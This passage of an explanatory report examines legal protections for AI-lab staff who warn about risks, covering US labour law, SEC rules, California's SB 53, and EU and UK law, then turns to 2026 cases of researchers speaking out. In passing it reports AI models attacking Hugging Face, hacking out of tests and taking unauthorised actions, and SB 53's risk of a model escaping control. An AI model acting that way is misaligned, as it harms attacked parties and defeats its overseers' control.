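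A company can usually enforce a non-disparagement agreement because it is a contract, as Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams shows, but there are exceptions. Since 2022, California has required exit agreements to leave people free to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace and to give them at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have just met that minimum.

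OpenAI's terms may also have been weak because employees, when they received equity, had agreed only to sign a release of claims. A former employee could have argued that she owed OpenAI nothing more than a promise not to sue. OpenAI backed down before a court had to decide.

The US National Labor Relations Act contains a broader exception, protecting most private employees, unionised or not, when they act together over pay and working conditions. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, ruled against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had offered severance agreements to staff it was laying off. One clause forbade them to discuss the terms with anyone. Another, which had no end date, forbade statements that could harm the hospital or its representatives, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions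 Violate Employee NLRA Rights*. The Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering such an agreement. OpenAI's exit form contained similar restrictions.

An employee has six months to file a charge. The Board can order the company to withdraw the clause and to reinstate unlawfully fired employees with back pay, but it can't fine the company.

The Act doesn't cover independent contractors or supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement in tasks such as hiring, disciplining or directing others. The head of a lab's safety team would therefore have no protection under *McLaren Macomb*, although a junior member would. Brundage managed researchers at OpenAI, so he would probably have counted as a supervisor.

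The Act protects even the employees it covers only when they speak about their working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. An op-ed by Ines about a dangerous model looks a lot like those leaflets. She would have a stronger case if she and her colleagues complained together that the lab punished people for raising safety concerns, because that complaint is about how the lab treats its staff.

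*McLaren Macomb* may not last. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling against the hospital in September 2024 but did not decide whether such clauses are unlawful in general, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *McLaren Macomb v. NLRB*. The Board's acting general counsel withdrew the official guidance on the decision in February 2025, though Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) notes that a judge still applied the decision in May 2026.

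The Board, too, had applied *McLaren Macomb* that April, to a telecom retailer whose non-disparagement clause was expressly meant to be "as broad as possible". It did so because it lacked the three votes it traditionally needs to overturn a precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*. The Senate has since confirmed a third Republican member, as Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported, which gives the Board the votes it needs. Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* lists the decision among those that the Board's general counsel wants to challenge. The new majority first reversed a precedent about workers who lose their temper on picket lines, and it could easily reverse *McLaren Macomb* next.

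OpenAI's 2024 terms might have been unlawful even under the older rule. According to the appeals court's opinion in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, the judge who first heard the hospital's case applied that rule and found the clauses lawful, noting that they were voluntary and did not affect benefits workers had already accrued. OpenAI's terms did put accrued benefits at risk. If the Board returns to the older rule, companies will probably be able to offer extra severance pay in exchange for silence again, but threatening vested equity would still be legally risky.

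### Reports to the SEC, and the complaint about OpenAI

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale of shares in the United States. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids hindering anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects former employees and contractors as well as current staff.

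It also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made people give up whistleblower awards. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected.

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule, in a letter that The Washington Post made public. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to waive their right to such awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

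The 2024 exit form that Vox published allowed people to give information to government agencies, so parts of the complaint were presumably about other agreements or older versions. The SEC is not known to have brought a case.

The rule helps AI staff only when the danger also matters to investors. If Ines's lab told investors that it tests every model for biological risk, and she knows it skipped this one, she can report it to the SEC. If the lab then fires her for reporting it, she can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. But the SEC has no authority over a release that is merely reckless.

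Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to list their shares on a stock exchange, which would give staff more to report. A company has to describe its main risks when it sells shares to the public, and then publish regular reports. A seriously misleading statement about safety in one of those documents could break securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 would protect employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor.

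A stock market listing would not give staff any new right to talk to the press, and it may make them quieter in the months beforehand. Securities law limits how a company, and people speaking for it, may promote its shares before a sale, so lawyers often tell all staff to avoid discussing the business in public. A researcher's warning that a model is dangerous is unlikely to promote the shares, but a cautious lawyer may not want to rely on that distinction. Former employees who speak only for themselves have much less reason to worry.

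### California's SB 53

Ines gets most of her protection from SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The whistleblower section, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. She may report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not retaliate against her for such a report or use a contract to prevent it, so Ines's confidentiality agreement can't stop her from making one to the attorney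 general.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Ines tests models for dangerous abilities, so she almost certainly qualifies. It is less clear who else does. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that the definition might include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or only a few people on the safety team. The definition excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to test models.

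A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
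- by escaping the control of its developer or user

An epidemic started with a model's help fits the definition of a catastrophic risk. If Ines feared instead that the model would encourage suicidal users to harm themselves, the danger would not qualify, even if hundreds might die, because they would die one at a time. LawAI points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers a danger to even one person.

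SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophe would also not have covered Sayidali and colleagues' imaginary employee if she had predicted only what happened in the Hugging Face hack. Nobody has reported damage from the hack anywhere near the $1 billion threshold.

An older section of California's Labor Code might have protected her. It applies to any employee, covered or not, who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 has expanded what employees of frontier labs can report under that section by giving the labs new legal duties. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The larger labs must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and may not make materially false statements about those risks.

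Under these duties, the release would be unlawful if Ines's lab had promised outside testing for biological risk in its published plan and then skipped it. Ines or anyone else on the staff could report it without having to estimate how many people might die.

An employee who sues for retaliation has to show only that her report contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies discriminating against anyone.

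Courts can also order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff. LawAI puts the state's own penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee would worry a lab far more than that penalty.

SB 53 does not expressly protect statements to the public, even in an emergency. LawAI doubts that reports to officials will achieve much, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law. An employee who reports a model could have good legal protection and still see the lab release it on schedule.

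### Other states and Congress

New York's older law would have suited Ines better in some ways, because it also covers contractors and requires no minimum number of deaths. Connecticut and Illinois have followed California more closely. Connecticut's protections for staff at frontier labs took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). They cover reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, according to Ogletree Deakins, another law firm. Illinois's governor signed a similar act on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini. The act includes whistleblower protections and internal reporting processes, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

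With a federal law, employees wouldn't have to work out which state's rules apply. US Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security flaw that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

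They could take such reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager with the power to act. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could go to federal court and have a jury hear the case. If she won, she would get her job back, twice the pay she had lost, and damages. No contract could waive these rights, including one that requires private arbitration, as OpenAI's exit terms did.

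The bill would have fixed much of what the *Right to Warn* signatories complained about. They also wanted to be able to go to the public, but the bill would not have protected anyone for talking to a journalist.

The bill has not become law. In June 2026 LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee in May 2025 as its latest action. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written in favour of it. Also in June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections their best chance of a vote.

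By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and the amendment is not known to have been adopted. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, senators will have to start again with a new bill.

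The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, includes whistleblower protections. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the override covers the whistleblower sections of laws like SB 53, AI staff could lose state protections as they gain federal ones.

### Europe

European law comes closer to protecting someone who writes an op-ed. The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and their protection took effect on 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders and former staff. LawAI notes that, unlike SB 53, the directive also protects family members, which matters because couples in the industry often both work at AI companies.

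A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe what she reports is true. She can report inside the company or directly to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has an anonymous channel for this. If her employer then punishes her, the employer must prove it had another reason. No contract can remove these rights. She may also reveal a trade secret if she reasonably believes this is necessary to expose the breach.

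She may also go public if, for example, an authority she reported to has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. She may also do so if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

These protections apply only if there is a breach, but the AI Act makes breaches easier to find. Companies with the most powerful models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so releasing a model with weak safeguards against biological misuse might itself be a breach. The directive also treats conduct as a breach if it obeys a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Ines, whose contract is Californian, probably couldn't use these rights, though a colleague in the lab's Dublin office probably could.

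Google DeepMind's main office is in London, where British law applies. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a likely danger to somebody's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It covers statements to the press only under strict conditions, for example when the worker has already told her employer, is not acting for personal gain and is behaving reasonably. Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void. Google's lifelong ban on criticism therefore couldn't have stopped Sofia Liguori from properly reporting a danger to life, but it might still have covered general criticism of the company's military work.

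### Ines's options

The table assumes that Ines is right about the danger and that her lab has followed its published safety plan. The last three rows show what would change if Congress passed the bill or if she worked in Europe.

| Law | Write an op-ed | Report to a regulator | Tell a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labour law | Probably unprotected, since it is about a product | Protected only for labour complaints | Protected if they are discussing working conditions |
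| SEC rule | Unprotected | Protected only if the lab may have broken securities law, and only at the SEC | Unprotected |
| SB 53 | Not expressly protected | Protected, at the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected if the colleague is her boss, or is a covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Unprotected | Protected, and so is telling Congress | Protected if the colleague is her boss or can act on it |
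| EU rules, in Dublin | Protected if there is a breach and either officials failed to act or the danger is imminent | Protected if there is a breach | Protected through the company's reporting channel |
| British law, in London | Protected under strict conditions | Protected at an official body responsible for the subject | Protected if she is telling her employer |

Telling a colleague is the least risky choice in practice, since the lab will seldom object to staff discussing a model among themselves. But while SB 53 protects Ines if she tells the head of safety, it doesn't if she tells a friend on the sales team who can't do anything about the problem. The lab could also say that the friend had no need to see the test results she shared.

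An employee should be careful about which documents she takes to a regulator. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 stops her lab from using a contract to block a report about a catastrophic risk, but it has no rule on how many of the lab's files she may copy to support her report.

The op-ed is the hardest to protect. California forbids employers from controlling their staff's political activities, and its Supreme Court has interpreted these to include supporting a cause. If Ines wrote in favour of a bill requiring independent testing and used only public information, she could reasonably argue that the lab couldn't fire her for it. An article urging people not to use her lab's new model would be much harder to defend as political activity.

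If she reported to the attorney general before publishing her op-ed, SB 53 would protect her only against punishment for the report. If the lab fired her the morning after the op-ed appeared, it would have to prove that it would have fired her even without the report, and it could point to the op-ed as the reason.

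## Can researchers now warn the public without resigning?

The law would give Ines little help if her lab fired her over an op-ed. But in September 2026, several researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI published warnings as alarming as hers, under their own names, in reply to a colleague who had just resigned. No outlet has reported that either company punished them.

### What Coxon posted

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On the evening of 8 September, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, which Revkin (2026) reproduced in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*.

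Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would behave responsibly. He called this a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). He hoped the US labs would agree to slow down together, and thought preventing a worldwide race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

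In one post, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Hinton had described holding back to avoid harming his employer. Coxon's word "sensible" suggests that people also hold back because they worry that warning of human extinction will make them look ridiculous. Resigning doesn't remove that worry, since a former employee can sound just as ridiculous.

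Coxon doesn't say in any of the seven posts that Anthropic had stopped him from saying anything. In the last one, he asked researchers still at the labs whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He didn't tell them to quit, and his appeal makes sense only if he thought they could speak up without leaving.

He had little time to learn what people at Anthropic thought. He told Mills he had been there for four months. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) notes a report that he had joined only in July and critics who put his stay at six weeks. By any of these counts, he knew OpenAI far better. He also worked on making models more capable, so he may have seen little of Anthropic's safety work. If nobody else had spoken, his description of what Anthropic's senior people say in private would be fairly weak evidence.

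The announcement was well prepared. Eighteen minutes before the first post, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive that quoted him, according to paddo, who thought anyone leaving with a message would do the same. A current employee would find this harder, because she would have to get the press office's agreement or talk to reporters without its knowledge.

### Colleagues who agreed and kept their jobs

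Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied the same night that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

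Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, began his own thread by saying that he was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

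A few people at OpenAI joined in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", and two members of its safety staff said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down, paddo reported. Then on 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Coxon's colleagues strongly supported his claim that insiders are frightened, but gave much less support to his claim that Anthropic is to blame, so they agreed with less than the headlines suggested. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic think AI could kill everyone, but he also said the company was trying its best, which is at odds with Coxon's charge that it is acting irresponsibly. Marks wrote about AI developers in general. He said the models that had hacked their way out of tests came from "multiple developers", and the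 companies had already announced those hacks. Benton's endorsement was the broadest, but it was only two words long, so it is unclear whether he accepted Coxon's accusation against Anthropic as well as his description of insiders' fears.

Amodei disagreed with Coxon about what to do. Coxon had suggested a ban. The day before his CNN interview, Amodei had published an essay on pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting the training of models. In paddo's view, the two men had never disagreed about the danger, only about who should control the technology. Once the chief executive has said on television that he mostly agrees with a critic, a junior researcher at Anthropic can say so too without much fear. paddo's conclusion that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing" is too dismissive of this effect on staff.

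Hubinger spoke several days before Amodei did, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that Nolan said could approach $2 trillion. In its official statement to CBS, Anthropic was more conventional and referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The statement is compatible with Hubinger's post, since even the strongest safeguards in the industry may be inadequate. But an investor who read only the statement would not have learned that the person in charge of alignment research saw no clear path to solving the problem.

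Nobody has reported that Hubinger, Marks or Benton suffered for what they wrote. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates frank talk about extinction, but that week was unusual. More than 100 million people had seen the post that Anthropic's alignment lead agreed with, so firing the lead for agreeing would have harmed the company much more than the agreement did. Public attention gives less protection to someone who posts the same opinion when no audience is watching how the company reacts.

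According to paddo, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people hide an opinion because they expect disapproval, until somebody states it openly and they learn how many colleagues share it. Each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. If that is what happened, Anthropic's staff may have been free to speak for some time and lacked only an occasion. Coxon's resignation may have helped those who stayed by giving them one.

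paddo also thought that the replies explained why the resignation spread so far. By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's explanation of why he left OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Lichtenberg put more weight on timing, because by September large majorities of Americans had turned against new data centres and were readier to listen to the industry's critics. He also warned that people can come to believe a claim simply because they keep hearing it, so the size of an audience doesn't make a warning any truer. Both explanations are plausible and nobody can rerun the week without Hubinger's reply. If paddo is even partly right, a colleague who stays and confirms a warning can add a lot to its force.

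Coxon proposed a temporary ban and asked lab researchers to speak up, contrary to Forlini's (2026) complaint that he never told people what they should do about the danger. But Coxon offered little to readers who work outside the labs.

### The July letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than a thousand lab employees had signed a public letter about the speed of AI development. The letter followed the security incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed.

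The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories say that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

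Far fewer people had signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024, and those still at OpenAI had done so anonymously. The signatories in 2026 included Amodei, Pachocki, the chief scientist of Meta AI and the Google vice-president responsible for AI safety. The larger number doesn't show a great advance in free speech, because the two letters had different aims. The 2024 signatories made demands of their own employers, whereas the 2026 signatories asked the government to act and blamed competition for the race without blaming any competitor. Employees whose chief executive had also signed the 2026 letter took little risk by signing it.

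The personal comments beneath the letter are more revealing. When the site listed 1,171 signatories, 76 of them, about one in 15, had commented. All the comments are in a personal capacity, according to a note. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. That includes OpenAI, though he didn't name it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with new models. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

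The letter's effect is hard to judge. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training, partly in response to the concern expressed in the letter, while they investigated how their models had taken unauthorised actions. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

### Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind

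While he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Alex Turner tried for months to change one of his employer's decisions. He objected to military and immigration contracts, not to the race that alarmed Coxon, but his essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes in unusual detail what an employee can say inside a lab and what happens next.

In February 2026 Turner emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, asking them to stop selling services to US immigration agencies. None replied. Later that month the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic was refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner wrote in a DeepMind discussion channel that the industry should stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart.

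He understood that Google disliked people organising through its large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately about a petition. About 250 people signed it within a day or two, asking Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed the same lines. Even in the discussion channel, which only DeepMind staff could read, some colleagues only hinted that they might leave if Google signed, in words vague enough to deny later.

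Turner also took vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms. The terms would bar Google's AI from choosing and attacking targets without appropriate human control, and from turning bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts. Google could overrule it, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to every employee working on AI. Turner wanted to prevent managers from quietly ignoring objections.

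The managers quietly ignored the proposal itself. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They didn't answer his message until he reminded them, and one then sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he wouldn't hear back for months. Turner offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions and got no reply.

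In late April, after more than 600 employees had signed another letter asking Google to refuse classified work, news broke that it had agreed to a classified contract with the Pentagon. The contract let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It said the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful government operations. Turner found out from a Signal group. He left on 9 June without another job.

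Turner doesn't describe any punishment. On his last day he pointed out in the discussion channel that Hassabis had claimed Google's AI principles hadn't changed, although Hassabis had co-written the announcement that removed their ban on weapons. Many colleagues replied that they were disappointed. An employee who can write this about his chief executive in front of all or much of the company's AI staff has a fair amount of freedom to speak internally, but the post had no visible effect on the contract.

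Managers had kept telling Turner not to worry, because the leadership cared about the same issues and wouldn't sign. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they were wrong and shared it widely, but didn't persuade them. The managers may have been sincere. But reassurance can keep people quiet about as well as a rule can, because employees who hear that their bosses share their concerns have less reason to go to a newspaper.

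Turner never spoke to journalists during the campaign, even off the record. He wanted to change Google from within and to treat Dean fairly, and he doesn't say that Google's press rules held him back. The New York Times reported on the petition, although he had told people not to share it.

The campaign's clearest effect came from a public brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. In March, 18 people from Google DeepMind signed it, eight of them because of Turner, and Dean signed it too. The New York Times then reported that the signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, which had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. Turner thinks this slowed the negotiations. Google still signed a deal about six weeks after the report.

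The 2018 protest, which Meredith Whittaker helped organise, shows that employees can sometimes change a decision of this kind. Turner had considered a mass resignation but decided that Google wouldn't care about losing 100 ordinary engineers. He thought a handful of stars had leverage, and that Google could break up a larger group by offering its most senior members huge bonuses to stay. So he hoped that Dean would threaten to leave, which in Hirschman's terms would be voice backed by a credible threat of exit.

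In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that a threat would have won at least some binding limits in the contract. But a threat could have failed, especially if Google's leaders feared the US government more than losing Dean. He left in August to start a company, and no public information connects his departure to the contract.

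Turner concluded that society can't rely on people with strong ethics to resist pressure inside companies, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. One failed campaign is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since Google had withdrawn from a Pentagon drone competition that February after an internal ethics review. His experience is better evidence that a company can let its staff object as much as they like if it faces no consequences for ignoring them.

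### Rules on posts, the press and internal reports

None of the three companies appears to have published its rules on what staff may post or when they may talk to journalists, so outsiders have to infer the rules from what staff do and what happens to them afterwards.

| Company | What serving staff said publicly in 2026 | Published route for concerns | Known limit on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three researchers backed Coxon, and one said the company had no clear plan | A policy on suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Confidentiality |
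| OpenAI | Its chief scientist urged caution, and two safety staff wanted the labs to slow down | A policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous Integrity Line | No trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects |
| Google DeepMind | Staff backed Anthropic in court, and one published an essay on governance | None comparable | Older contracts ban criticism for life, though Google says it doesn't apply this to leavers |

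Internal reporting lines like OpenAI's handle possible violations, and neither Coxon nor Turner had one to report. Coxon thought the whole AI race was a mistake, a question a compliance team has no power to decide. Turner opposed a contract that Google was legally free to sign.

These two needed a way to dispute a company's strategy and get an answer. Turner's yearly report to staff would have partly met that need, since managers who overruled the review body would have had to admit it. A company could do something similar for safety by letting any researcher send the board a written objection to a release. It could then publish how many objections the board had rejected without revealing trade secrets.

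Staff who post about risk now usually say they are speaking in a personal capacity. Marks did so, and the July letter applied the same label to every comment. Even so, Marks's remark about senior employees carries weight only because he works with them.

OpenAI's unwritten rules may have been stricter two years earlier. *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 newsletter by thezvi, describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of why OpenAI fired him. He said that, besides an alleged leak, the company objected to his telling a think tank and a friend that AGI would probably become a government project. OpenAI had complained, he said, that he "engaged on policy in a way they didn't like". He said such conversations were normal there, and several dozen former colleagues agreed. If his account is right, OpenAI once held a fairly mild policy opinion against an employee, whereas in 2026 two of its safety staff could tell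 the public that the whole industry should slow down.

That isn't enough to show that OpenAI's staff now feel secure, especially since the company fired three of their colleagues on 1 October 2026 for allegedly mishandling information. Two days later, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit and written in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants. He may have had several reasons for leaving, but he had already left when the essay made the news. Publishing a long article in a national magazine is a bigger step than replying on X, and staff may still find it easier to do after they leave.

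### Does it depend on rank, on the company or on the target?

The people who spoke most bluntly in September were mostly senior, although Gao, who called the race deadly, has an ordinary research title at OpenAI. Turner's reasoning about stars suggests that seniority might protect them, since a lab can replace an ordinary engineer far more easily than the head of its alignment research. But protection may not be the only reason most of them were senior. Marks said that senior people are more worried, so they may have more to say. Journalists also pay more attention to them, and a junior researcher could have posted something just as frank without any newspaper noticing.

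It clearly matters which company a researcher works for. Anthropic has always argued that AI is dangerous and that careful people should therefore build it, so an employee who says that AI could kill everyone is repeating part of the company's own case. Hinton's warnings, by contrast, reflected badly on Google's chatbot. Still, the September replies are a poor basis for ranking the labs. Coxon had just left Anthropic, so its staff were the obvious people to answer him, and we can't infer much from three replies from one company about the thousands of people who didn't reply.

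Whether researchers can speak out and keep their jobs probably depends most on whom or what they criticize. Nearly everything that current employees said in 2026 concerned the technology, the AI race or the government. The July letter named no company, Marks spoke of developers in general, and the brief that Dean signed attacked the Pentagon. Amodei could agree with Coxon about the danger because agreeing didn't by itself commit Anthropic to stopping anything. Much of what employees said matched what their own leaders had said or were about to say, so it wasn't dissent.

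There are exceptions. Hubinger was talking about his own employer when he said Anthropic had no plan clearly on track. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, published the essay *Trust is not Governance* while he still worked there. Turner says it reaches the same conclusion he did, that Hassabis's seat at the table has produced little. Kirsch is not an executive, and he was writing about a company whose older contracts forbid criticism. His case is the best evidence so far that ordinary researchers can criticise their employer in public and stay, but it is only one case, and his subject was how the company governs itself.

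Ines could now post that she thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, add that her views are her own, and expect to keep her job. She could also sign a letter asking governments to slow the industry down, and her boss would probably have signed it too. But she wants to say that her lab should not release a particular model next week. That would mean criticising a decision her employer has not yet carried out, and she would need confidential test results to make the case. None of the researchers who spoke up in 2026 and kept their jobs is known to have said anything similar.

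## What did leaving give these people, and what did it cost them?

If Ines wants to argue publicly that her lab should hold back next week's model, she will probably have to resign first. She could then publish her argument but not the test results behind it, and she would lose access to future results. Several people have left on similar terms since 2024, and they have used their freedom in very different ways.

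### Kokotajlo's forecasts

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that predicted the course of AI year by year. He promised a sequel. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later and limited how much he could speculate publicly, and the sequel never appeared. OpenAI's limits don't fully explain this, because Kokotajlo has written that he originally meant to keep predicting all the way to AGI but "chickened out".

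After he resigned, he founded a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and finally wrote the sequel with the blogger Scott Alexander and three others. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and his coauthors said they had drawn on trends, war games, comments from experts and "experience at OpenAI". His confidentiality agreement still applied, so he presumably used the judgement he had formed at the company and left out the facts behind it.

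Some readers took the title to mean that the group expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been the single most likely year when they published, but that their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not) were somewhat later. Kokotajlo has kept revising his forecasts, which cover several different milestones:

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
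|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely single year, with a somewhat later median |
| December 2025 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Median of mid-2028 |
| September 2026 | AI can do the whole of AI research, not only the coding | About 50 per cent by the end of 2028 |
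| November 2026 | AI becomes more competent than any human expert | More than 50 per cent before 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the change in April. One was METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for this length from five and a half months to four. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported slightly earlier dates again. The November figure comes from a podcast debate, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), in which the other guest put the same chance at around 20 per cent.

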